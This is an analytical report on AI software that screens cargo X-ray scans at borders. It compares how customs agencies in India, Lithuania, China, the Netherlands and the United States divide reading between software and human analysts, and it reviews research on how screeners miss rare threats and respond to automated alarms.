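The best figures come from *Advancing Intelligent Logistics* (2025), which used scans from Malaysian customs ports. Its detector sorted items into 11 classes, such as refrigerators, drums, food and metal scrap. Most of these are ordinary goods, so the 98 percent largely measures how well the software recognizes cargo. The count of 160 test scans excludes background images, which contain nothing to find, and the study does not report how often the software would flag a clean container. The detector had the most trouble with mixed loads. The data came from a private company that employed some of the authors, who acknowledge that one company's images may not represent the variety of real cargo.

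Alotaibi and Nasrabadi reported that their best network detected 8,680 anomalies, missed 2,583, and wrongly flagged 4,415 of 12,000 normal pieces. They tested it on CargoX, a collection whose anomalies are synthetic, as McEldowney notes in another study that used it.

About 66 percent of the pieces that this network flagged contained an anomaly, but nearly half of all the test pieces contained one. If ten out of 10,000 trucks carried contraband, the same error rates would produce seven or eight correct detections and almost 3,700 false alarms. Only 0.2 percent of the flagged trucks would be carrying contraband.

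Even that calculation is too favorable to the software, because it treats a truck as a single piece. A full scan contains many pieces, and each could set off a false alarm. If a scan had 24 pieces and the software had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would flag 21 percent of clean trucks. The researchers also chose their threshold using the test results, which a port cannot do because it does not know which of the trucks it cleared were carrying something.

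Bueno Rodriguez, Hrytsiuk and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulation to Real Scans*, tested what happens when the cargo changes. Their scanner uses muons, natural particles from cosmic rays that penetrate dense cargo, so the error rates do not apply directly to X-rays. They trained a network on simulated scans of a single liquid tank, then tested it on two tanks side by side. They measured the chance that a scene with contraband scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With a simple scoring method, this measure dropped from 0.983 to 0.379 on the new layout, which means clean scenes usually scored higher than those with contraband.

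A different scoring method, which looked for errors concentrated in one spot, performed much better, and the table shows its results. The team then tried the software on six real scans, and it marked the right place in all six, which is encouraging for a network trained entirely on simulations. However, every real scan contained contraband, so the test could not measure how often the software would flag a clean load.

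Software at a port could still perform well despite these results. China and Tsinghua University trained their first version on up to millions of past scans, far more than any of these studies had, and an agency can retrain its software on its own traffic. But none of the three studies measured both detection and false alarms on real, ordinary port traffic, so their percentages are not a safe guide to what a port would miss. The kinds of error probably carry over, since clutter, unfamiliar objects and changes of layout are all common at ports. Testing has gaps outside cargo too. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, found that published tests of X-ray detectors were often incomplete and contradicted one another.

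### Beirut: every image read correctly

Software can also identify everything in a container without revealing what matters about it. Karim Chebaklo, a board member of the Beirut Port Authority, describes such a case in *What Beirut's Port Scanners Miss About Militant Supply Chains* (2026). The port's new scanners handle 60 to 100 containers an hour, compared with about 40 a day for the old equipment. Software checks each image for anomalies and compares it with the manifest.

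The system cleared a container of lithium batteries and, a few days later, a container of small drone propellers. Both shipments were legal and matched their papers, and nothing in the documents connected them. Chebaklo then saw news reports that militias in Lebanon were importing parts and assembling attack drones. He went through the port's documents by hand and found that imports of fiber-optic cable had surged. According to the broadcaster Al Hurra, Lebanese imports in that category rose from 83,000 tons in 2023 to 146,000 tons in 2024.

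Chebaklo does not trace any particular shipment to a drone, and the rise in cable imports is only circumstantial evidence. He argues that the software did the task people gave it, but that the task was incomplete because nobody had set it up to connect shipments or flag a sudden rise in imports. He wants ports to share data with one another and with security agencies so that someone can see the pattern.

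The evidence was in the shipping records, which risk-targeting software analyzes. Better image analysis would not have helped, because the images were never in doubt. Risk-targeting software would also have a threshold problem, because many companies import batteries, propellers and cable for ordinary reasons, and a system that flagged every such combination would mostly flag those companies.

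## Who looks at an image the software has not flagged?

Image-analysis software does not flag most scans. In the invented example of 10,000 trucks, two of the 9,792 cleared trucks carried contraband. Whether anyone had a chance to catch those two depends partly on whether staff are assigned to look at images the software has not flagged.

Customs services differ on who looks at images the software has not flagged. In India an officer reads every scan, with the software's results alongside. Lithuania's software ranks the scans and analysts begin with the riskiest. China is piloting a system in which software does the main reading and experts supplement it. In the United States, officers have so far read the scans themselves, but CBP wants software to take over some of that work.

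### India: an officer reads every scan

Indian officers use their own expertise and the models' results to mark each image "suspicious" or "not suspicious", as Utpat and colleagues describe. The software cannot clear anything by itself, so officers also examine the images it has not flagged. An officer who knows that the models found nothing may look less carefully, a tendency that researchers have tested in experiments on analysts.

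India can do this partly because it scans selectively. Its national targeting center sets risk criteria, and only consignments that meet them are scanned. Although a person looks at every image, containers whose paperwork seemed safe pass without anyone looking inside.

The officer's verdict could be a very useful record. When the models pass an image but an officer marks it suspicious and a search confirms the suspicion, the service has found a mistake by the software. Utpat and colleagues write that officers' feedback helps to monitor the models, but they do not say whether anyone counts these cases. The measure they report is the models' hit rate, and an image on which the models predicted nothing cannot affect it.

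### Lithuania: analysts start at the top of a list

Lithuanian analysts used to have to read every scan. When all the country's border posts are open, there are around 1,000 images of trucks and rail wagons a day, according to *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study. Trains were the hardest to check because a train can have about 60 wagons, each with its own customs documents, and the analysts have at most 30 minutes for all of them. An analyst working alone would have 30 seconds per wagon. In that time, the analyst also had to match the wagon to its declaration by hand and decide whether a poor image needed a second scan.

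The customs service and Novian, a Lithuanian IT company, spent about two years building DIRVA, a system that cost roughly €2.2 million and was meant to take over much of this work. DIRVA opens a case for each scan, checks whether the image is usable, identifies the vehicle type, reads the wagon's number and finds the matching declaration. An algorithm chosen for that vehicle type then looks for anomalies, gives the image a percentage risk score, and draws a box around anything that may be undeclared. Analysts at the service's headquarters see vehicles from all border posts ranked by risk.

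An analyst always makes the final decision on whether to rescan a vehicle or search it. According to the WTO, the database holds every case, along with the algorithm's metrics, users' actions and the results of physical inspections. If the recorded actions include opening an image, the service could check whether anyone had viewed a particular wagon's image before the wagon left.

The WTO presents the old duty to review every image as a problem, which suggests that the duty has gone, but it does not say whether analysts still open the low-ranked images when they have time. Suppose one analyst has half an hour for a train of 60 wagons. Spending two minutes on each of the six riskiest leaves 18 minutes for the other 54, or 20 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each of the six uses up the half hour, and the other 54 wagons leave with their images unread. An agency can end up with unread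 images in this way without deciding that software may clear them.

The difficulty is when the scans arrive, more than the total amount of reading. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 images take a little over eight hours, about one person's working day. But scans arrive in bunches, and the WTO notes that analysts often had to interrupt their work when new ones came in. In a quiet hour, they could go back to images that nobody had opened. It would be too late to stop the train, but the service could learn which images its ranking had placed too low.

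### China: the machine reads first

China's customs service is piloting what it calls "primary analysis by machine and supplementary analysis by expert" in some districts. The eventual aim is "replacing people through machines", according to a World Customs Organization case study, which compiles what Chinese officials told the organization's visiting experts in late 2024.

The World Customs Organization's section on image analysis does not specify whether "supplementary" means that the experts check every image after the machine has checked it, or only the images that the machine flags or cannot interpret. It also does not state who makes the final decision in the pilots, or what the system records when no expert is involved.

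The customs service reports that some of its offices have needed 57 percent fewer people since it introduced the software. If those people had spent all their time reading images and the number of images stayed the same, each remaining analyst would have to read 2.3 times as many to cover them all. Faster reading could make that possible, but leaving some images unread would be easier. The figure is weak evidence, though, because it covers offices that scan express parcels as well as those that scan containers and vehicles, and the case study does not link it to the machine-first pilots.

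The service also reports that the software is about as accurate as an officer with two or three years' experience. It plans to use its better-developed detection algorithms, such as those with accuracy above 95 percent, nationwide. Accuracy is a poor basis for deciding which images can go unread. If accuracy means the share of all images classified correctly, and 0.1 percent of images contain something that should be flagged, a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9 percent.

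### The Netherlands: all three in one interface

Dutch Customs has considered using fully automated, partly automated and human interpretation of scans side by side. According to WCO News, it joined the ACXIS research project partly to process more scans, and one of the project's objectives was an automated support system for image analysts. By 2023 the agency was short of staff and had a growing number of declarations and more need for real-time processing. In its slides from July of that year, it asked for a single user interface with all three options.

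This is attractive because an agency could let software clear the scans it reads most reliably, perhaps those of empty containers, and have people check mixed loads. The agency would need a rule for assigning each scan to one of the three options. The slides do not include one, which is unsurprising because the agency was still preparing its first semi-operational test.

### How the order of reading changes the number of misses

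A calculation shows why the arrangement matters so much. Suppose again that ten of 10,000 trucks carry contraband, and that the software and the analyst, each working alone, would flag 80 percent of the trucks with contraband and 2 percent of the clean ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

If the analyst sees only the images that the software flagged, and can dismiss them, officers search a truck only when both are suspicious. The detection rates multiply:

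0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64

If the analyst reads every image and a flag from either is enough for a search, contraband gets past only when both miss it:

1 − (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.96

| Arrangement | Images a person reads | Contraband trucks flagged, out of 10 | Clean trucks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst without software | 10,000 | 8 | 200 |
| Analyst reads only what the software flags | 208 | 6.4 | 4 |
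| Analyst reads everything, and either can flag | 10,000 | 9.6 | 396 |

When analysts read only the flagged images, misses rise from 2 to 3.6, so the agency catches less than it did before it bought the software. The arrangement still looks good to staff at the port, because analysts read 98 percent fewer images and officers rarely search a clean truck.

The figure of 9.6 is optimistic because software and people will often fail on the same dense or cluttered loads. It also assumes that officers search everything the software flags, but in India the officer can overrule the software. The figure of 6.4 is probably pessimistic, because an analyst with a box drawn on the screen and plenty of time should confirm more than 80 percent of the correct flags.

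An agency can also reduce the damage by lowering the threshold. A flag that sends an image to an analyst takes up perhaps a minute, while one that sends a truck to be searched can take two hours. Software that only selects images for a person to read can therefore flag far more of them. Suppose that at the lower threshold it flags 95 percent of the trucks with contraband and 20 percent of the clean ones. The analyst now reads about 2,000 images instead of 10,000. If the analyst still detects 80 percent of the contraband in those images, the two together catch 0.95 × 0.80, or 76 percent. If the extra time per image raises the analyst's detection rate to 85 percent, they catch 81 percent, slightly more than the analyst did by reading everything.

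More generally, let *s* be the share of contraband that the software passes on to the analyst, and let *a* be the analyst's detection rate when reading everything. Machine-first reading catches more only if the analyst's detection rate on the selected images is higher than

*a* / *s*

If analysts find 80 percent of contraband when they read every image, and the software flags 95 percent of the images that contain contraband, then analysts who read only flagged images have to detect about 84 percent of the contraband in them to do as well, which seems achievable. If the software flags only 80 percent, the analysts would have to be perfect just to break even. An agency that wants to stop reading unflagged images therefore needs to know how much contraband its software misses and how much better its analysts become when they have fewer images to read.

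### What CBP has planned

At American land crossings with portals, officers in remote command centers flag the scans, so an officer has already looked at any scan without a flag. CBP has been working for several years to change this arrangement.

A 2022 CBP privacy document describes a pilot of "automated threat recognition" that the agency expected to run between 2023 and 2024. FedScoop's *CBP still working toward anomaly detection algorithms at the border* reports that CBP planned to give companies about a million images of trucks and cars to develop their software with, and that one of the first algorithms would check whether a truck or trailer was empty. Defense Daily's *CBP Releases Draft Solicitation For Anomaly Detection Algorithm For Scanners* reports that CBP sought algorithms that would help operators analyze images and eventually automate the process. In 2023 CBP awarded three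 contracts for developing algorithms and a fourth for an independent review of systems and design, according to GAO.

Eric Hysen, then chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security, gave the clearest official statement of the aim that September in his testimony *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023) to a House subcommittee. He argued that requiring CBP staff to review every scan before admission would either slow trade dramatically or take a massive increase in hiring. Instead, anomaly-detection models would provide "a comprehensive first-line review" and staff would concentrate on riskier shipments. This seems to mean that people would not look at some of the scans. Hysen did not say how risky a scan would have to be before a person saw it, or how the department would check the rest.

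CBP's later statements are vaguer. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the algorithms should "reduce the time needed to conduct review of low-risk trade and travel", which could mean a shorter review or none. Sabatino wrote in January 2026 that CBP would use AI "to reduce manual image analysis". At the hearing, she said AI reduces the time needed for manual review and lets the agency focus on the greatest risks, FedScoop reported.

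At the end of April 2026, CBP asked companies for information about AI tools for reading scans. Its systems were producing tens of thousands of images a day, and it warned that the volume "can be overwhelming for human operators", according to Washington Technology's *CBP seeks AI solutions to keep pace with rising volumes*. The agency asked for performance figures on four tasks: finding anomalies, checking the load against the manifest, spotting modifications to the vehicle, and detecting contraband. It wanted algorithms that would connect to its own data platforms and work with a "human in the loop". CBP called its frontline staff its "most critical asset".

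MeriTalk reported that CBP was also interested in tools that divide an image into regions, highlight areas of interest and assign risk scores to support an officer's review. A risk score would work with any of the arrangements used abroad. CBP could show it beside every image, as India does with its models' results, or use it to rank the images, as Lithuania does. It could also set a score below which no one opens the image, and neither outlet's account of the request rules that out.

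Companies had until May 30 to reply. A MeriTalk report that month describes models that flag contraband for officer review, but again does not say what happens to scans the models do not flag. In August, CBP's field operations office issued a strategy that runs to 2030. Its objective for automation is a centralized platform that gives officers operational data in real time, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBP's Office of Field Operations Unveils 2026–2030 Strategy*. Such a platform could support either more human reading of scans or less.

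### Could people read every scan?

Hysen's argument depends on how many people it would take to read the images. CBP scanned over 17 million containers, rail cars and vehicles with its large machines in fiscal 2025, by Sabatino's count. Two years earlier it scanned 9.2 million, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Border Enforcement, Security, and Trade (BEST) Facilitation Act of 2024* (2024). If the counts are comparable, the number of scans to read has nearly doubled.

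If each image takes one minute to read (an assumption, since some will take seconds and others much longer), 17 million scans take about 283,000 hours, or the work of roughly 160 people who each read for 1,800 hours a year. Scanning every car, truck and rail container that enters by land would produce about 115 million images a year and require about 1,070 readers, equal to about 3 percent of the nearly 34,000 staff in CBP's field operations office. Night shifts, breaks, training and second opinions would raise the number of readers, perhaps to two or three times that. Calling this expansion "massive" seems too strong, though it would be big for an agency that already leaves some scanners idle for lack of officers.

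The Senate committee's report describes a cheaper way to get images read. A bill from Senators James Lankford and Mark Kelly proposed a five-year pilot in which trained technicians, who would not be law enforcement officers, would read the images and recommend whether to admit the vehicle or inspect it. A supervising officer would make the final decision. The committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 in April 2024 and presented it as an addition to CBP's investment in AI. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the pilot would need 200 technicians and 40 supervisors and support staff, and would cost $168 million through 2029. The office assumed that technicians would read only some of the images, but did not state what percentage.

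The technicians would have worked in 12 regional command centers. Lithuania already centralizes its image review this way. Regional centers would let ports share analysts and could save on construction, because GAO found that some ports need a new building for image review before their scanners can operate. The centers would need a way to receive scans from the ports. In January 2025 CBP closed its first solicitation for a platform that would send images from any portal to its cloud in real time, in a standard format, so that officers elsewhere could read them.

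Avoiding delay is a better argument for machine-first reading than reducing headcount. The analyst has to finish before the vehicle reaches the booth, or the line stops. San Ysidro handles more than 40,000 passenger vehicles a day, an average of 28 a minute. If CBP found room to scan all of them, and each image took about a minute to read, about 28 analysts would have to be reading at any moment, with many more at rush hour and fewer at night. Software could absorb the peaks without replacing anyone for the rest of the day if CBP raised the cutoff for human reading only when the line grew too long, but the port would then miss more at its busiest times.

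### Consistency, fatigue and the case against

Customs services have other reasons for wanting software to screen images first. China argues that using the same algorithm everywhere holds every office to the same standard and leaves officers less discretion, which lowers the risk of corruption. An officer who wants to help a smuggler can report that an image looked clean, but it is harder to let a truck through after the software has flagged it, provided the system records the flag.

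Human analysts differ in what they notice, so if one overlooks a load, another may catch it at the next port. If every port runs the same algorithm and no one reads the unflagged images, a type of load that the software misses once will tend to get through everywhere. Having people read some of those images would give the agency a second, different way to notice such loads.

The argument from fatigue is that reading thousands of nearly identical scans is tedious and people do it badly. An article in WCO News, illustrated with equipment from the scanner maker Nuctech, describes a contest in which machines had a higher positive detection rate than human operators. Only experts with more than ten years' experience did slightly better than the machines, and people took 45 times as long on average to analyze an image. The speed difference is easy to believe, but the detection result is harder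 to interpret because software can raise its detection rate by flagging more images, and results from a contest may not hold for ordinary traffic.

Independent evidence would help agencies, but they may struggle to find it. Many vendors make great claims for software that detects weapons in baggage and parcel scans, but the EU Global Threats programme (2026) noted that these claims have been difficult to verify independently.

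An agency that stops reading unflagged images loses one way to find out when its software is wrong. Lithuania improves DIRVA with the results of physical inspections, but officers mostly inspect wagons that already seem suspicious. If analysts never open the low-ranked images and officers never search those wagons, the database will contain no evidence that the low scores are wrong. Random searches of cleared vehicles could fill part of the gap, as could having analysts read a random sample of unflagged images without seeing the software's scores. Reading the sample would be much cheaper than searching vehicles, but it would reveal only contraband that a person can see in the image.

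### What "human in the loop" can mean

An agency can truthfully describe all of these arrangements as having a human in the loop. Utpat and colleagues use the phrase for the field image analyst, who reads every scan and gives feedback on the models. In a system that shows analysts only flagged images, the phrase means that a person approves each search. The analyst can then dismiss a false alarm and spare the driver a pointless search, but can't catch a miss, because the image of a truck that the software wrongly passed never reaches the analyst. The software alone clears that image, even if the agency's policy is that a person always makes the final decision to search.

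In a case described in Hysen's testimony, a model flagged a suspicious pattern in the crossing history of a car approaching the booth at San Ysidro. The officer considered the alert and sent the car to secondary inspection, where officers found more than 75 kilograms of narcotics. The model was risk-targeting software, and its alert supplemented the questioning that the officer gave every driver. Without an alert, the officer would still have judged the car, the driver and the documents, if only for less than a minute. An analyst who receives only flagged scans has no chance to judge the others.

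Under a machine-first system, CBP's booth officers would still meet the driver of every truck, so no truck would enter without some human check. But booth officers rely on the command center to read the scans. At present, a "no anomaly" message from the center means that a colleague looked at the image and saw nothing suspicious, but if software reads the scans first, it could mean that no one looked. An officer with doubts about a driver should know whether anyone has looked at the image.

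Once the planned common viewer can attach decisions to scans, the agency's records should also distinguish images an analyst reviewed from images no analyst opened. If police later find drugs in a truck that CBP cleared, investigators will need to know whether an analyst misread the image or never opened it. They should examine training or workload if the image was misread, and the threshold and whoever set it if the image was never opened.

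## How well do people catch what the software misses?

An analyst who opens an image the software has not flagged is looking for something that is almost never there. Psychologists who have studied this kind of search with airport baggage, medical scans and simpler pictures have found that people usually miss rare things more often than common ones. They have also found that advice from software helps people with some images and hinders them with others.

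### Rare things get missed

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The pictures were semi-transparent and overlapped, much like objects in an X-ray of a bag. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when one display in a hundred did.

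Training does not stop screeners from missing more forbidden objects when those objects are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this effect in officers who had just qualified to work at American airports. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers searched five sets of bags, and forbidden objects were rare in all but the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

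In *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), 71 working screeners read images of bags in two one-hour sessions. Half the images contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other, which is still far more than any airport sees. The screeners found a smaller share of the weapons when weapons were rarer.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers in daily work than in the session.

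People also tend to miss more of the kinds of object that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. In the invented example of 10,000 trucks, only 0.1 percent carry any contraband, so any one kind would be rarer than that.

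The main challenge to this research came from Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They gave 20 people a similar task, but half of them had a key that reversed their previous answer. Without the key, misses rose from 10 percent when tools were common to 31 percent when only one display in 50 contained a tool. With the key, misses rose only from 4 to 10 percent, which could have been chance. Many of the misses were apparently slips, in which people noticed the tool only after they had pressed the button for "nothing there".

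That is encouraging for cargo, where analysts usually have more time than these people, who took three seconds or less. But only ten people had the key, and each saw just 20 tools at the lowest rate, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Slips also seem unlikely to explain the missed cancers, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Some studies find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found none even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. That would fit the other results, since people don't need to search much for an obvious target.

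### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of eye-tracking research, reports that searchers look directly at fewer of the objects in each image. They also want stronger evidence before they report a target. The usual reason for thinking so is that false alarms fall along with detections, according to Cox's (2026) conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*.

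An analyst's willingness to say yes works much like the software's threshold, except that nobody sets it. Psychologists separate it from the ability to tell targets from harmless objects, which they often measure with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who finds 90 percent of targets and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean images scores 2.56. Someone who finds 80 percent and wrongly flags about 4 percent gets the same score. The second person is equally able but more reluctant to flag an image, and so misses twice as many targets.

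Buser interprets the screeners' results this way. They found fewer weapons when weapons were rarer, but also raised fewer false alarms. (She uses a variant of d′, because she found that the standard version gives misleading results for X-ray images.)

Researchers disagree about how much stopping a search early explains why people miss rare targets. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects that explanation for dynamic search. Truck scans are still images, so the early-stopping explanation may hold for them.

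Telling analysts to take their time would help only with early stopping. It would not reduce their reluctance to say yes, and the burden of false alarms at a border port can only increase that reluctance. An analyst who has sent 50 trucks in a row for searches that found nothing will probably want better evidence before sending the next one.

### Ignored alarms and unmarked bombs

Some airports use software that draws a red frame around anything in a bag that might be an explosive. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how well screeners work with it. They recruited 100 screeners at an international airport and showed each of them 384 images, for up to 15 seconds per image. Sixteen of the images contained a bomb built into an electronic device.

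Two groups saw the devices in separate trays, one with the software and one without. A third group had the software but saw the devices inside packed bags, which is harder. The simulated software framed 12 of the 16 bombs and wrongly framed 34 harmless images. The table shows the results for the two groups with software. Its last two rows are calculated from the published rates.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
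|---|---|---|
| Framed bombs that screeners flagged | 58% | 46% |
| Unframed bombs that screeners flagged | 40% | 18% |
| All bombs flagged | 54% | 39% |
| All bombs flagged if every framed image led to a search | 85% | 80% |

The software helped, because the group with software and trays found more bombs than the group without software. But both groups found fewer bombs than the software alone, which framed 75 percent of them. Screeners dismissed about nine in ten of the false alarms, but also about half of the real ones.

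This is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people stop believing an alarm that is usually false. The same team's earlier study, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), found that screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets when only 30 percent of the software's alarms were correct. It recommends giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond whenever fewer than 50 percent of alarms are correct. Border software will nearly always be below that level because so few trucks carry contraband.

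The unframed bombs are the closest match to a truck that software wrongly passes. Screeners missed 60 percent of them in trays and 82 percent in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to over-reliance on the software. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, including the absence of an alarm, without enough checking.

They may be right, but the experiment does not establish it. These bombs were very hard to recognize. Even in the easier condition, screeners dismissed 42 percent of the ones that had a red frame drawn around them. Difficulty alone could explain why screeners missed 60 percent of the unframed ones. A better test would be to check how often screeners without the software found the same four bombs, but the analysis does not report those bombs separately.

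A later experiment had much better results. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 screeners and analyzed the results of 99. The software again framed three-quarters of the bombs, 48 of 64. Depending on the group, screeners found 90 to 93 percent of all the bombs, so even if they found every framed one, they must have found at least 60 percent of the unframed ones.

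The most likely reason for the difference is that the bombs in 2022 were inside electronic devices, which hid the wires and other parts that screeners learn to look for. In 2025 the researchers inserted the bombs into ordinary images of bags. Screeners seem to be a good backup for software only when they know what the target looks like.

Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Studies of experts doing work close to their real jobs found a much weaker bias or none. Cargo analysts may therefore be less prone to it, although those with a queue of trucks also have an incentive to finish quickly.

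### Marks in the wrong place, and risk scores

The 2025 experiment was mainly about a different error, in which the software put a red frame around something harmless in an image that also contained a gun or a knife. The software looked only for explosives. Screeners who saw these false alarms had a detection rate for knives about 8 percentage points lower than those whose false alarms were all on clean bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent.

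One possible explanation is that screeners check the framed object, decide it is harmless, and stop looking. In cargo screening, software that draws a box around an odd but legal part of a load could distract an analyst from contraband elsewhere in the truck. If officers then searched only the marked area, the record would show an ordinary false alarm.

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared ways of presenting the software's results. Eighteen students at Tsinghua University looked for weapons and blades in simulated subway baggage, with software that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. One version showed only "danger" or "safe". Another added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain results.

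With the simpler version, when the software was right 70 percent of the time, students and software together scored about 70 percent higher on d′ than the software alone. When it was right 90 percent of the time, the gain was only 11 percent. With the four-level version, students using software that was 90 percent reliable scored a d′ of 1.87, while the software alone would have scored 2.56.

Each group had only six students, so the exact figures mean little. But the result suggests that more detail about the software's confidence could make decisions worse, which is a reason for CBP to test the risk scores it has asked companies about before showing the scores to analysts.

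Zhou also tried a version that hid the images the software judged safe. Students using the 70 percent software had little faith in it and called it unacceptable in interviews. Those using the 90 percent software rated it highest of all, although the software was set to judge three of every 30 forbidden items safe. Students could not correct those errors because they never saw the images.

### From cabin bags to trucks

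All of these experiments used bags, medical scans or laboratory pictures, so any conclusion about trucks is partly a guess. The contest between machines and human operators that WCO News described does not help much, because it tested each alone.

The prevalence effect probably carries over to border screening. Researchers have found it in several kinds of work, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists, airport officers and drivers looking for hazards among the people affected. Cry-wolf effects probably do too, since most border alarms will be false. The percentages measured in other settings may not carry over.

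A cargo analyst's job is harder than an airport screener's in some ways. Containers are much bigger and more cluttered than cabin bags. Airport screeners have a list of forbidden objects with fairly familiar shapes, whereas a cargo analyst may be looking for any block or gap that doesn't fit the load. This is closer to looking for the hidden bombs in the 2022 study than the recognizable ones in the 2025 study. An airport can also check a suspicious bag in minutes, so flagging a bag causes much less delay than flagging a container.

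Cargo analysts can also compare the image with a manifest, which helps. At least when no line is building up, they may have more time than airport screeners, who take three to five seconds per bag on average, according to a figure that Fleck and Mitroff cite. They may also have some opportunity to change their minds. An analyst who realizes a mistake can call the officer at the booth, which works like the correction key, but only until the truck leaves.

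### When person and software miss the same loads

If the software and the analyst each detect 80 percent of contraband and their errors are independent, both miss only 4 percent. If they miss exactly the same loads, both miss 20 percent, and the analyst has added nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

0.04 + 0.16*r*

where *r* is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

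The correlation can be high even if the analyst never sees the software's result. Suppose that 80 percent of contraband is in easy loads, where the software and the analyst each detect 95 percent of it. The other 20 percent is in dense or cluttered loads, where each detects only 20 percent. Each still has an overall detection rate of 80 percent:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80

But the share that both miss is now

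0.80 × 0.05² + 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.13

| Errors | Contraband that both miss | Share of the software's misses that the analyst catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 80% |
| More common in the same difficult loads | 13% | 35% |
| Identical | 20% | 0% |

An agency that knows only the two overall detection rates cannot tell which row applies to it. It also needs to know how often analysts find contraband that the software missed, which could be anywhere from 0 to 80 percent of the time in this example.

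Software and analysts miss some of the same items for several reasons. Dense loads leave little for either to see, and software trained on past seizures may share officers' blind spots. If analysts relax when they see no alarm, they also become more likely to miss what the software missed. An agency can address this last cause simply by changing what analysts see and when.

In the airport experiments, screeners found 18 percent of the unframed bombs in the hardest condition and at least 60 percent in the 2025 study, which gives some idea of the possible range. But the researchers placed the frames by hand, so they chose which bombs the simulated software would miss. Real software probably fails more often on images that people also find difficult.

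Checks that use different evidence are more likely to catch what both the software and the human reviewer miss. Clutter in a scan image doesn't affect a sniffer dog, although dogs can fail for other reasons. Adding a backscatter image to a transmission scan can also help. A second program trained on the same images would probably help less than a dog or a backscatter image.

### Shorter shifts and slower reading

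European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image reading, but the evidence for such a short limit is weak. In Buser's laboratory experiment, some screeners read images for an hour without a break and others took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. The two groups detected weapons equally well, and neither got worse over the hour, though the group without breaks reported more distress.

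Buser then worked on a four-month study at an international airport, where 22 screeners worked in a remote room for up to an hour at a time and read about 250,000 images. Their detection of inserted threats declined during a session only when they read many images per minute. They could stop whenever they felt tired, and did so after about 35 minutes on average, so the study does not show what would happen if an employer made them continue.

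Differences between screeners accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in detection, while time on task, workload, the date and the time of day together accounted for less than 2 percent. This suggests that a command center reading scans from several ports should limit how many images an analyst reads per minute and find out which analysts need more training before it fine-tunes the length of shifts.

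Slowing people down has not worked well by itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and other researchers to reduce the prevalence effect, including forced slower responses and two people searching together. Only one improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It interrupted the normal work with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right.

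### Practice, feedback and inserted threats

Those bursts resemble the fourth set of bags that the new airport officers searched. At the start of a shift, a port could give analysts a few minutes of practice on scans full of known contraband, with immediate feedback. The practice would cost little, but analysts would flag more clean trucks afterward, and searching those would be expensive.

Airports already make threats appear more common by inserting pictures of them into 1 to 4 percent of real images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* notes that this also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. But the benefit is uncertain. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known answers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

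Training analysts on harmless goods may help too. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* taught novices to recognize 14 categories of permitted items, then had them search simulated bags for items that were not permitted. The novices searched effectively across four experiments. This training seems well suited to cargo because images of legal goods are plentiful, but trucks carry far more than 14 kinds of goods.

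### Second readers and first impressions

A second reader helps most when working alone. Two people who search together can talk each other out of a suspicion, and an analyst who knows that a colleague has already cleared an image may look less carefully. Even independent readers will share some errors, because both are used to finding nothing. Reading every image twice would take about twice as many readers.

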